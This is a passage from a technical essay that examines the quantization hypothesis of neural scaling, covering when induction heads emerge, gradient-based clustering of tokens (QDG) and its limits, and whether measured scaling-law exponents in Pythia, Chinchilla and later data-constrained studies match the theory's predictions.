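Aoyama and colleagues varied the last two. They found that model size had no significant effect on when induction heads emerged, but batch size B and passage length C did. The number of training steps before emergence was approximately

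574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B counts passages per batch and C counts tokens per passage. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The timing was also similar across three random seeds in the six set-ups that they repeated.

For Pythia, with batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each, the formula predicts that the score starts to rise at about step 390, or after 820 million tokens. This is compatible with heads that are well developed by step 1,000.

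The formula also means that the number of tokens a model sees before induction heads emerge depends on the batch size. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. The 2023 derivation for data instead treats the number of examples needed for a skill as fixed. Induction heads do recur across model sizes and seeds, but the similar token counts at which they emerge in Pythia partly reflect a shared training recipe.

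### What the training data controls

A more direct test is to change how often induction would help. The hypothesis predicts that a skill used twice as often takes about half as many steps to learn. Aoyama and colleagues selected training passages to vary the share containing a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens, while keeping batch size and passage length the same.

More repetition led to stronger induction heads and a steeper rise in the score, but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began. The hypothesis predicts that more repetition leads to earlier emergence, and the correlation was in that direction (−0.64, p = 0.12). Because there were few set-ups to compare, this is only weak evidence against the prediction. The result also depends on how acquisition time is defined. If two scores start rising together but one rises more slowly, the slower one will reach any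 fixed threshold later. If acquisition means reaching a threshold, repetition would affect when the model acquires the skill, even though it doesn't affect when the score starts to rise.

In another experiment, they generated text from the statistics of natural word pairs and controlled two quantities separately. Frequency was the share of tokens that had already occurred in the passage, so the model could try to copy what had followed them earlier. Reliability was how often the same token followed again. They trained 60 models with different combinations of the two.

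Induction heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability was 90%, but not when the two numbers were swapped, even though 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. Reliability mattered more than frequency throughout. A fitted curve suggests that for the best head's predicted score to reach one half, reliability must be about 37% when frequency is 10% and about 89% when frequency is 1%.

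These results count against a simple rule based on how often copying gives the right answer. They fit better with the broader claim that models learn quanta in order of usefulness, because copying helps less when it usually gives the wrong answer. But this experiment shows only whether the heads had formed by the end of training, not when they formed.

Usefulness doesn't explain everything either. Aoyama and colleagues also generated text in which the current token carried no information about the next one, except through the repetitions they added. The prefix-matching measure detected no induction heads, even when frequency and reliability were both 90%. Other measures showed some induction-like behaviour, so the models may have learned a different way to use the repetitions.

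The difficulty of building the circuit also affects when a model learns induction. The two-layer models with altered keys learned it earlier than the ordinary ones, even though both saw the same data and induction was equally useful to both. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, adding more kinds of character delayed matching, while adding more labels delayed copying, and either change delayed the whole circuit. A single use frequency for induction can't account for these effects.

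### Heads that change their role

In the simplest version of the hypothesis, a model that has learned a quantum keeps it, but individual heads are less stable. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which represent the task shown by the examples in a prompt. If a prompt pairs several countries with their capitals, the output of the function-vector heads represents something like "give the capital". Adding that output to the model's internal state on another prompt can make the model perform the task even if that prompt has no useful examples.

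In seven Pythia models, each examined at eight checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No function-vector heads turned into induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations. Induction may be a simple precursor that training replaces with a more effective mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is spread over more purposes. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still substantially damaged the models' ability to learn tasks from examples. But the precursor explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never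 had a high induction score.

The removal experiments also narrow the 2022 claim about in-context learning. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads reduced accuracy on example-based tasks by about as much as removing random heads did. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the loss gap between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by that loss gap, so their result is compatible with the removal experiments.

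Despite these changes, the average score of the strongest induction heads levelled off or declined only slightly, so the models did not necessarily lose the ability to copy. Tigges and colleagues found a similar pattern in the circuit that completes sentences with names. In the 160M Pythia model, one name-mover head took on its role after about 4 billion tokens and lost it after 30 billion, but performance on the task remained stable. The same types of head continued to perform the task, although the individual heads in each role changed. A quantum could therefore last as a skill even if the parameters that implement it change.

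### Whether induction can stand for rarer skills

The induction head is a fairly good example of a discrete skill at the level of behaviour, because models acquire it suddenly and it recurs across sizes and random seeds. It doesn't fit the idea of an indivisible module well, and its frequency in the data is not the only thing that determines when models learn it. Even if it passed all these tests, we would learn little about the many rare quanta that the hypothesis requires.

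One reason is that Olsson and colleagues came to study the induction head by looking for the cause of a bump they had noticed in the mean loss. They point out that the emergence of a skill such as arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve. A skill that stands out in the mean loss is therefore likely to be unusually common and to be learned unusually abruptly. Yet *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) describes the formation of induction heads as a standard reference point for claims about sudden learning.

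The training conditions for rare skills are also very different. If induction were the most common quantum in the theory, it would help on about 8% of tokens, or about 166,000 tokens in each Pythia batch. By the same power law, the quantum at rank one million would help on about one token in 40 million, or one every 19 batches. A model might partly forget such a rare skill between examples, but this is hardly a concern for induction.

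Many rare quanta would presumably be facts, such as the title of a musical, rather than general procedures. Models learn induction abruptly at least partly because several parts have to work together. If a model can already recall facts of a certain kind, it may not need a new circuit to learn another, so there is less reason to expect a long plateau and a sudden drop in the loss.

The evidence on mechanisms that form later is mixed. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector scores rose gradually from about step 16,000 until the end of training, whereas induction scores jumped early. These scores were averages over many heads and tasks, so they could hide separate jumps.

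*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports a more abrupt change in OLMo-2's retrieval heads, which find relevant information in a long text and copy it. Their number stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose by a factor of about 3.5. But the 45 checkpoints were about 86 billion tokens apart on average, many times the amount of text in which induction heads usually form, so a gradual increase could look like a jump. The model also had retrieval heads long before the rise, so this single run doesn't show a model suddenly learning a rare skill it had lacked.

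## Does clustering tokens by gradient reveal separate skills?

The formation of induction heads leaves a visible bump in the mean loss, but rarer skills would not. Nobody has a list of these skills either, so finding them requires sorting tokens by skill without knowing the skills beforehand. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed a method for this called Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). It groups tokens by which changes to the model's parameters would improve their prediction.

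The gradient of the loss on a token contains one number for each parameter. If a model has a module for continuing number sequences, strengthening it would help predict the next token in both "2, 4, 6," and "Chapter 7, Chapter 8, Chapter". The gradients on those two tokens should therefore be large in that module, point in similar directions there, and be close to zero elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues use similar gradients as a sign of similar mechanisms, an approach they call crude.

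### From gradients to clusters

QDG has six steps:

1. Choose tokens that the model predicts well.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token and write it as one long vector.
3. Divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction matters.
4. Compute the cosine similarity C between every pair of vectors. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
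5. Convert each cosine to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(C)/π, which lies between 0 and 1.
6. Apply spectral clustering to the resulting table of similarities.

Imagine a network with only four parameters, and four tokens with the gradients P = (1, 1, 0, 0), Q = (3, 3, 0, 0), R = (0, 1, 1, 0) and S = (0, 0, 0, 2). Compared with P, the other three give:

| Pair | Cosine | Angle | Angular similarity |
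|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 0° | 1 |
| P and R | 0.5 | 60° | 0.67 |
| P and S | 0 | 90° | 0.5 |

Q's gradient is three times as long as P's, but normalising removes the difference. P and R each depend on two parameters and share one of them. P and S share no parameters, but their angular similarity is 0.5.

Spectral clustering links the tokens in a network, with stronger links between more similar tokens. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from those links to give each token a short list of coordinates, so that strongly linked tokens end up close together. A simpler algorithm, k-means, then uses the coordinates to divide the tokens into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups in advance.

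Because unrelated tokens have a similarity of about 0.5, every token has a moderately strong link to thousands of others. The algorithm can largely discount these links if they are about equally strong, but they can distort the groups if their strength varies, for example because some gradients are noisier than others.

### Which tokens the method was given

Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, not counting its embeddings. They selected 10,000 tokens from the Pile's test set that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the correct token a probability of at least 90%. They set the number of clusters to 400, for an average of 25 tokens per cluster.

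They gave two reasons for the loss limit. A model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for that token that clustering could find. They also expected tokens with very low loss to be monogenic more often. The limit therefore makes clean groups more likely, but the results can't show whether typical tokens fall into such groups. Most of the mean loss comes from tokens that the limit excludes.

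They used only the gradients of the attention layers and the MLP layers, which process each position separately. They left out the embedding and unembedding parameters, which convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores for tokens. These parameters are numerous, and their gradients may reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation in between. They also left out layer norm, which rescales the model's internal vectors, because its gradients seemed less informative in toy experiments.

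The method needs a lot of memory and computation, even for such a small model. At four bytes per number, 10,000 gradients would take up about 750 gigabytes. Computing the similarities for all 50 million pairs took a few hours on one A100, a processor built for AI work. Michaud and colleagues describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable.

### The missing induction cluster

Michaud and colleagues also excluded tokens that the model could predict by induction. They removed a token if it completed a sequence of three tokens that had already occurred in the text. They did this because such tokens are very common and could have crowded out other skills, and because QDG had trouble grouping them together in early trials.

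This is a serious problem for a method meant to find quanta, because induction is the best-understood candidate and therefore the obvious test of the method. If QDG can't group tokens that rely on a known mechanism, then the absence of a cluster is not evidence that a skill doesn't exist.

The failure may occur because induction can produce any token as its answer, so two examples may have very different gradients in the final layers. Another possible reason is that several heads can do the same job, and different examples may depend on them to different degrees. If these are the reasons, QDG will probably miss other general procedures too, and will work best for narrow skills that always give similar answers.

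The filter missed some uses of induction, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it was not very comprehensive. A model can use an induction head when only one earlier token matches, or combine induction with another skill to predict a token that has not yet appeared.

### What the clusters contained

Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense to a human reader. One cluster contained number sequences, where the model had to predict the next number. These examples shared a rule, although their correct tokens differed. Another cluster contained line breaks in text whose lines all had about the same width. To predict these breaks, a model has to use the length of the current line as well as the words in it.

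Most clusters involved predicting one particular token. Michaud and colleagues read through the examples and found that the contexts in a cluster usually shared a reason for that token to come next, so the examples had more in common than the token itself.

They also ran QDG on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They again used 10,000 tokens and 400 clusters, but allowed a loss of up to 1 bit, which corresponds to a probability of at least 50%. They printed examples from four clusters:

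- "time" after "Once upon a"
- a comma after a phrase about time, such as "A few moments later"
- an opening quotation mark after words such as "Jack answered,"
- a noun that refers to something mentioned earlier in the story

The "Once upon a" cluster is weak evidence that the method can group tokens by mechanism. Many of the stories begin with this phrase, so the model receives the same input each time and the gradients are identical. Almost any clustering method would put these tokens together.

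The noun cluster is closer to a general skill. In one example, a girl learns that she must not touch a sunflower and later rides her bike past "the sun", where "sun" is the first part of "sunflower". Other examples involve a door, a wagon and a letter. The correct tokens differ, but in each case the model has to work out which earlier object the story mentions again. The cluster could also combine several skills, such as remembering the objects in a story and choosing the one that fits the verb.

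### Shared answers and shared mechanisms

Most clusters consist of predictions of a single token, so QDG may be grouping tokens by answer rather than by mechanism. Leaving out the unembedding gradients only partly solves this problem, because the answer also affects the gradients in every other layer.

To see why, consider one weight matrix at one position in the text. Its gradient is the product of two vectors. One is the activity entering the layer, and the other is an error signal that travels back from the model's output. The cosine similarity between two such gradients is therefore

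(cosine of the activities) × (cosine of the error signals)

Suppose the activities on two tokens have a cosine of 0.5. If the tokens have the same correct answer and their error signals have a cosine of 0.9, their gradients have a cosine of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the answers differ and the error signals have a cosine of only 0.1, the gradients' cosine falls to 0.05. The full gradient combines many such terms from different positions and layers, but the correct answer still influences it, most directly in the last layer. In earlier layers, the error signal has passed back through more of the network, so it carries more information about how the model reached its prediction.

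The gradient also depends on which wrong tokens the model considered. If s_v is the model's score for token v, p_v is the probability it gives that token, and y is the correct token, then

gradient of the loss = −Σ p_v × gradient of (s_y − s_v), summed over all v other than y

Suppose a model gives "8" a probability of 95% in two number sequences. In one, nearly all the remaining 5% is on "7", and in the other it is on a line break. The first gradient points towards parameter changes that separate "8" from "7", while the second points towards changes that separate "8" from a line break. QDG discards the length of each gradient and keeps its direction. It therefore measures how the model could move the remaining 5% to "8", which may involve different parameters from those that produced the 95%.

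So similar gradients are neither necessary nor sufficient for two tokens to share a mechanism. The clusters with varied answers are the best evidence that QDG detects more than the output, but even those answers have something in common. For example, a model may represent all numbers similarly at its output, which would make their error signals alike.

Michaud and colleagues relied on reading the gradient clusters. But when a small model is very confident of the same word in many places, the contexts will often be similar anyway, so a reader can usually find a shared reason for the prediction. A useful check would have been to group the same tokens by the correct answer and the few words before it, then see whether readers find those groups any less coherent.

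### One cluster per token

QDG puts each token in exactly one cluster, which makes sense only if the tokens are monogenic. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption likely unrealistic. In the four-parameter example, we would expect a cosine of 0.5 between two tokens that each use two modules equally and share one of them. QDG has to either cluster them together, which hides their difference, or separate them, which hides what they share. If many tokens use several skills, a cluster may represent a common combination of skills rather than a single skill.

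The researcher also chooses the number of clusters. Spectral clustering returns 400 groups when asked for 400, whether or not the model has 400 separate skills. Asking for fewer might merge number sequences with lettered lists, and asking for more might separate chapter numbers from dates. Michaud and colleagues say it is unclear beforehand which number to use, and they tried many values when they studied cluster sizes. Highlights from an interview with Michaud, *Eric Michaud on the Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, describe quanta as the smallest clusters for simple subtasks. But this doesn't tell a researcher when to stop dividing, since almost any group of different texts can be divided further. If quanta are real, we would expect some groups to stay intact over a wide range of settings and to reappear in models trained from other random seeds.

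The sample is also small compared with the number of skills in the theory. If use frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1.083, only the 475 or so most common quanta would appear at least once, on average, in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. More than half of the tokens would depend on rarer quanta. Choosing tokens that a small model predicts well removes many of the rare cases, but some tokens will still have no others like them in the sample. Spectral clustering assigns these tokens to clusters anyway, which may be one reason some clusters looked incoherent.

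### Looking inside the clusters

None of this shows how the model predicts the tokens in a cluster. Michaud and colleagues said their clusters give examples of skills for further study, not an understanding of the mechanisms. To confirm a mechanism, researchers have to intervene in the network, for example by switching off a component and checking whether predictions get worse on that cluster but not on others.

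Marks, Michaud and colleagues took this next step in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They clustered tokens from the Pile using the same Pythia model and several variants of QDG. Some variants used gradients with respect to the parameters, while others used the model's internal activity or the estimated effect of each component on the correct prediction.

For the parameter gradients, they increased the sample to 100,000 tokens. Spectral clustering would have required a table of 10 billion similarities, so they applied k-means directly to shortened gradients. They reduced each gradient to 30,000 numbers, each the sum of a random selection of the gradient's entries with random signs. This roughly preserves the angles between gradients, with a typical error in the cosine of about 0.006 if the gradients are spread over many parameters. This approach largely solves the computational problem,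 but it still assigns each token to only one cluster.

For the other variants, they used spectral clustering on 8,192 tokens and chose the number of clusters that gave the most clusters containing more than one context. This rule is less arbitrary than choosing 400 by hand, but it favours dividing the tokens into many small groups and doesn't measure how many skills the model has.

Marks and colleagues then looked for the mechanism behind each cluster using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Many of these features respond to a recognisable pattern, such as a particular number or a kind of verb. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the loss on a cluster's tokens, and kept the features with large effects. The estimates were approximate. They were generally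 accurate but sometimes understated the true effect, mostly in the earliest parts of the network.

This produced thousands of circuits. Two of the clusters they examined closely had each seemed to represent one mechanism but contained several.

In one cluster, the model predicted "to" before a verb. The cluster combined two mechanisms because they shared an answer and involved related grammar. The model used one when "to" came directly after a verb or adjective, as in "They were excited to", and the other when an object came first, as in "They asked us to". Both relied on features that detect verbs such as "remember" and "require", but they then followed partly separate paths to the output.

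The other cluster contained number sequences. Some features performed general succession, moving from many different numbers or letters to the next one. Others performed a narrow kind of induction, such as detecting that "3" had followed the current token earlier in the text. Together, the two kinds of feature predicted "4" after "Chapter" in a text that already contained "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3".

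Marks and colleagues used a stricter filter than the 2023 one to exclude tokens that induction could predict. They removed a token whenever it had already followed the same preceding token. But "4" had never followed "Chapter", so the filter kept it, even though the model used induction features to predict it. Filtering by text can therefore remove the simplest uses of a mechanism while leaving others in the data.

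These two cases pose different problems for treating a cluster as a quantum. The "to" cluster could be split into two quanta, one for each kind of sentence. Splitting the number cluster would not help in the same way, because succession and induction work together on a single token. That token is polygenic, even though the researchers selected tokens with very low loss. If the whole combination counted as one quantum, that quantum would be divisible, and its parts would also appear in other skills.

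*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) examined the same behaviour. It merged related features into larger nodes in many circuits, then grouped features that often ended up in the same node. This separated features that recognise an opening bracket from induction features, which supports the view that continuing a sequence involves several distinct jobs. However, features with different jobs can be parts of one mechanism, since a model may need to recognise the bracket in "(1)" and "(2)" before continuing the list.

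Switching off features also has limits as evidence. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), which built another circuit from the same cluster of number sequences, discusses why it is hard to infer causes in neural networks from this kind of comparison. For example, if two components can each do a job, switching off either one may change little, as Singh and colleagues found with their network's strongest induction head. A researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Marks and colleagues describe evaluating their clusters and circuits as an important open problem.

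### Newer ways to use gradients

Some later methods drop the assumption that each token depends on one skill. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) looks for directions in parameter space such that the gradient on any one example is approximately the sum of a few of them. Two examples can then share one direction and differ in the others, as P and R do in the four-parameter example. Kangaslahti and colleagues' POLCA method also allows a token to belong to several groups, but it uses changes in loss throughout training instead of gradients at the end.

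The 2025 decomposition also uses a different gradient. It measures how the difference between the model's outputs on two examples depends on the parameters, so the gradient doesn't depend on which token was correct. This avoids one weakness of QDG, which has to work with the small errors that remain on tokens the model already predicts well. But the researcher still has to choose how many directions to look for, and a direction that many examples share is not necessarily a skill that the model either has or lacks.

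Research on how circuits form also gives some support to the original intuition. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose that when different examples produce shared gradients during training, the model learns a shared solution that generalises. They report that this helps explain how circuits emerge. If they are right, gradients taken while a model is learning a skill could be more informative than the ones QDG uses, which come from a finished model.

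*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) measures similarity of output and similarity of mechanism separately for different continuations of a single prompt. It represents each continuation by its meaning and by the internal features that contributed to it, then forms groups that balance the two. Researchers can then look for continuations that mean much the same thing but come from different mechanisms, which QDG can easily miss. Because the method works on one prompt at a time, it can't list the skills that a model uses across a whole collection of text.

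Gradient similarity has also done poorly in a test where researchers already knew the mechanisms. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal report from the interpretability company Goodfire, Mayner compared ways of grouping small pieces of a network's parameters into larger mechanisms. Mayner had predicted that grouping pieces by the similarity of their output gradients would work better than grouping pieces that tend to matter on the same inputs, but it worked worse. The test grouped parts of a network rather than tokens, so it doesn't directly refute QDG, but it weakens the case for treating similar gradients as a sign of a shared mechanism.

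## Do the measured power laws match the prediction?

Michaud and colleagues used QDG's clusters to test the theory numerically, because a method that puts some tokens in the wrong group could still get the groups' relative sizes about right. If each cluster corresponds to one quantum, cluster size should fall with rank k as k^−1.083, the rate the theory predicts from Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083.

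Researchers can also test the hypothesis without using clusters. It predicts how the exponent for data should relate to the exponent for parameters, and they can measure both from the loss of trained models.

### The slope of the cluster sizes

To measure how quickly cluster sizes fall, Michaud and colleagues sorted the clusters from largest to smallest and plotted size against rank on logarithmic axes. The slope of the line is the exponent.

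The slope is hard to measure because each choice of the number of clusters gives a different curve. With 200 clusters, the curve has to end at rank 200. Some curves sagged in the middle or dropped steeply at the end instead of following a straight line. Michaud and colleagues plotted the curves for many choices together and measured the slope of their envelope, the outer edge of all the curves combined. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08.

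The researchers estimated that the method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so they counted the difference of 0.16 as within the margin of error. The estimate comes partly from a simulation with 1,000 invented skills. Each skill had a random vector, and each token's simulated gradient was a noisy copy of its skill's vector. When the vectors had 1,000 dimensions and the noise was strong, the curves looked much like those from Pythia. When the researchers varied the true slope from −0.8 to −1.5, steeper slopes generally gave steeper envelopes, with errors of around 0.2.

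The envelope therefore gives some information about the true slope, at least when every token depends on a single skill. But a slope near −1 can also arise without any power law. A clustering algorithm that divided 10,000 tokens evenly would produce 100 clusters of 100 tokens, 200 clusters of 50 or 1,000 clusters of 10. Each curve would be flat up to its last rank, and the envelope of the curves would have a slope of exactly −1. Spectral clustering does not divide tokens evenly, but the predicted slope differs from −1 by only 0.083, less than half the stated uncertainty.

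The researchers also measured the slope up to rank 1,000, but under the theory, only the 475 or so most common quanta should each be used at least once, on average, in a sample of this size. Selecting tokens that the model predicts well is also a problem, because the theory's prediction is about how often models use each quantum in text as a whole, and the selected tokens are not a random sample of it.

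### A test with a known answer

Michaud and colleagues also ran QDG on multitask sparse parity, where they had set the subtask frequencies. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons and took 10,000 examples that it solved almost perfectly. Examples from the same subtask had more similar gradients, on average, than examples from different subtasks. The envelope's slope was only about −1.1, compared with the true slope of −1.4.

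This should have been much easier than language, because every example depended on exactly one skill. Yet the method missed the known answer by 0.3, almost twice the difference that counted as agreement for Pythia. The error was also toward −1, as we would expect if the envelope partly reflects how the algorithm divides tokens.

If the method made the same error on Pythia, the true slope would be about −1.54, far from the prediction. There is no particular reason to think the error is the same for language, but a method that returns −1.1 when the true slope is −1.4 could return −1.24 for a wide range of true slopes.

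A small error in the slope is also a large error in what it implies about scaling, because the parameter exponent α is only the part of the slope beyond 1. The measured slope, with an uncertainty of 0.2 either way, allows everything from the first row of this table to the last:

| Slope of use frequencies | Implied α | Increase in parameters that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.04 | 0.04 | about 34 million times |
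| −1.083 (predicted) | 0.083 | about 4,200 times |
| −1.24 (measured) | 0.24 | about 18 times |
| −1.44 | 0.44 | about 5 times |

The cluster sizes are thus compatible with the hypothesis, but also with very different scaling laws. Michaud and colleagues called the measurement quite imprecise and suggested that clustering more tokens with better methods could make it more precise.

### The exponent for data

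The relation between exponents is a stricter test because it doesn't depend on clustering. In the 2023 derivation, an exponent of α for parameters implies an exponent of α/(1+α) for data, so the data exponent must be the smaller of the two.

The best-known measurements of both exponents come from the experiments behind Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

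L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the floor, and A and B are constants. They found α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. The hypothesis predicts β = 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25, which is fairly close. Some other theories of scaling predict that the two exponents are equal, and Michaud and colleagues noted that the Chinchilla values were slightly closer to their own prediction. They also compared exponents from several other studies, but found them too messy to support or contradict the theory.

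The Chinchilla result did not hold up. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the same formula to 240 data points and found a significantly different data exponent. The parameter exponent hardly changed:

| Measurement | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
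| Pythia, training steps | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |

The two exponents are almost equal in the refit, so the same experiments now favour the theories that Michaud and colleagues compared with their own.

The difference is probably too large to be statistical noise. If a developer divides a computing budget C optimally between parameters and data, model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Under the hypothesis, this exponent is 1/(2+α), or about 0.43. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 0.51 with a standard error of 0.02, about four standard errors away. With ten times the computing budget, the optimal model under the hypothesis has 2.7 times as many parameters and is trained on 3.8 times as many tokens. Under the refit, both grow by a factor of slightly more than three.

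The Pythia models' loss fell more slowly over training than the theory predicts. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents between 0.037 and 0.06 for different models, while the theory predicts 0.077 for all of them. On multitask sparse parity, by contrast, the loss fell faster with training steps than predicted.

The hypothesis could still be true despite the low Pythia exponents. The prediction for steps assumes that nothing else limits the model, but a small model trained on 300 billion tokens may run out of capacity, which would flatten the later part of its curve. Learning dynamics can also change the exponent. Both explanations are reasonable, but each weakens the test, because a theory that allows for enough disturbances can fit almost any exponent.

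### Why the same quantity is 0.08 in one study and 0.34 in another

Pythia's parameter exponent is about a quarter of Chinchilla's. The difference may come partly from how the two power laws treat the loss floor, E. The Chinchilla formula includes an estimate of E, while Michaud and colleagues describe a power law in Pythia's mean loss and give no floor. The hypothesis's prediction applies only to the reducible loss above the floor.

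Leaving out the floor can make an exponent look much smaller. Suppose the floor is 1.7 nats, a small model has a reducible loss of 2 nats, and reducible loss falls with model size with an exponent of 0.34. A model 100 times as large has a reducible loss of 0.42 nats. The total loss falls from 3.7 to 2.12 nats, and a power law drawn through those two totals has an exponent of only 0.12.

An exponent of 0.34 would also change the prediction for the cluster test, giving the use frequencies a slope of −1.34. The measured envelope slope of −1.24 is closer to that than to −1.08. Chinchilla and Pythia are different models trained on different text, so −1.34 may not be the right prediction for Pythia's clusters. Still, the comparison depends on how the researcher estimates the exponent as well as on how the algorithm groups the tokens.

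### Parameters and data as separate limits

A deeper problem is that the predicted relation treats model size and data as independent limits. Suppose a model has room for 10,000 quanta, but its training text contains enough examples of only 1,000. In the 2023 account, this model learns 1,000, and a model ten times as large would learn the same 1,000 from the same text.

Larger language models usually reach a given loss after fewer examples. The derivation cannot reproduce this because it assumes that models of every size need the same number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. If larger models need fewer, adding parameters both makes room for more quanta and lets the model learn more of them from the same data. An experiment that increases model size at a fixed amount of data would measure both effects together, so its exponent would not directly measure how use frequencies fall with rank.

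Michaud's January 2026 essay replaces the separate limits with a joint one. The loss still depends only on the number of quanta n that the model has learned, but n now depends on parameters and data together. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) writes the resulting law as

L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

where U is the number of unique training tokens, however many times the model reads them. With unlimited data, the loss falls as N^−α. With an unlimited model, it falls as U^(−α/(1+α)). The law therefore has the same two exponents as the original theory when only one resource is limited.

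Between those extremes, the quantity in brackets is proportional to 1/n, and the limits combine like this:

1/n = 1/(quanta the model has room for) + 1/(quanta the data can teach)

If the model has room for 1,000 quanta and enough data to learn 1,000, it learns 500. Increasing its capacity to 10,000 raises that to about 909 without any more data. A larger model can also learn a given number of quanta from less text, as real models do. However, the formula only describes this behaviour, because its way of adding the two limits was chosen for convenience and not derived from how networks learn.

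### How well the joint law fits

Xu and colleagues compared this law with alternatives in a setting where text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million unique tokens from DCLM, a large collection of web text. Training made many passes over the same text, and the researchers tuned the number of passes and other settings for each of the 20 combinations of model size and token count.

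In the experiments, larger models benefited more from extra data. The Chinchilla formula misses this because its data term doesn't contain the model size, N. With the constants that Xu and colleagues fitted, the formula predicts that going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.35 nats for every model. Their best-fitting law instead gives about 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest.

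That law, which they call SoftQ, adds one constant to the quanta law:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply SoftQ switches between the limits. When ρ = 1, SoftQ is the same as the quanta law. When ρ is very large, the model learns nearly as many quanta as the tighter limit allows, as in the 2023 account.

Xu and colleagues also tested a 2023 formula by Muennighoff and colleagues, which modifies Chinchilla's so that repeated text and excess parameters bring diminishing returns. The table gives each law's typical (root-mean-square) error in nats. For the held-out test, the researchers fitted each law to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the five runs with 400 million. They also fitted the laws to earlier results from Kim and colleagues.

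| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 runs | Held-out runs | Kim and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law did better than both additive formulas on every test, although it has the fewest adjustable constants. This is the best quantitative result so far for a scaling law derived from the hypothesis. The law extrapolated fairly well to larger amounts of data, and it was more accurate than Chinchilla's formula on runs from another group.

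But it mainly supports the idea that model size and data interact. The quanta law and SoftQ both assume the relation α/(1+α) between the exponents, so their success doesn't test that relation separately. A more direct test would keep the joint form, fit the data exponent freely, and check whether it is still close to α/(1+α).

The fitted constants are also hard to reconcile with the theory. If α comes from how often text calls for each skill, it should be similar for models trained on similar text. Xu and colleagues took their training data from a subset of DCLM that Kim and colleagues had prepared, yet the exponents from the two sets of runs were far apart:

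| Law and runs | α | Floor E, in nats | Implied slope of use frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta, Xu and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.23 | −1.14 |
| Quanta, Kim and colleagues | 0.50 | 2.32 | −1.50 |
| SoftQ, Xu and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.31 | −1.14 |
| SoftQ, Kim and colleagues | 0.59 | 2.44 | −1.59 |

The exponent rises and falls with the floor, as in the invented example above. In the held-out test, both laws have a floor of practically zero, which would mean that a large enough model with enough data could predict text perfectly. The runs probably cover too narrow a range to determine the constants. Xu and colleagues' largest model has 20 times as many parameters as their smallest, and the amount of data varies only fourfold. Over such a range, a low floor with a shallow power law can look almost the same as a high floor with a steep one. The laws can then accurately predict the loss of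 a slightly larger run without revealing the distribution of skills.

The sharpness ρ also differed, at 0.80 for Xu and colleagues' runs and 1.45 for Kim and colleagues'. A model with room for 1,000 quanta and enough data to learn 1,000 would learn about 420 at ρ = 0.80 and 620 at ρ = 1.45. The two groups used somewhat different architectures and learning-rate schedules, so how the capacity and data limits combine may depend on the training recipe as well as the text.

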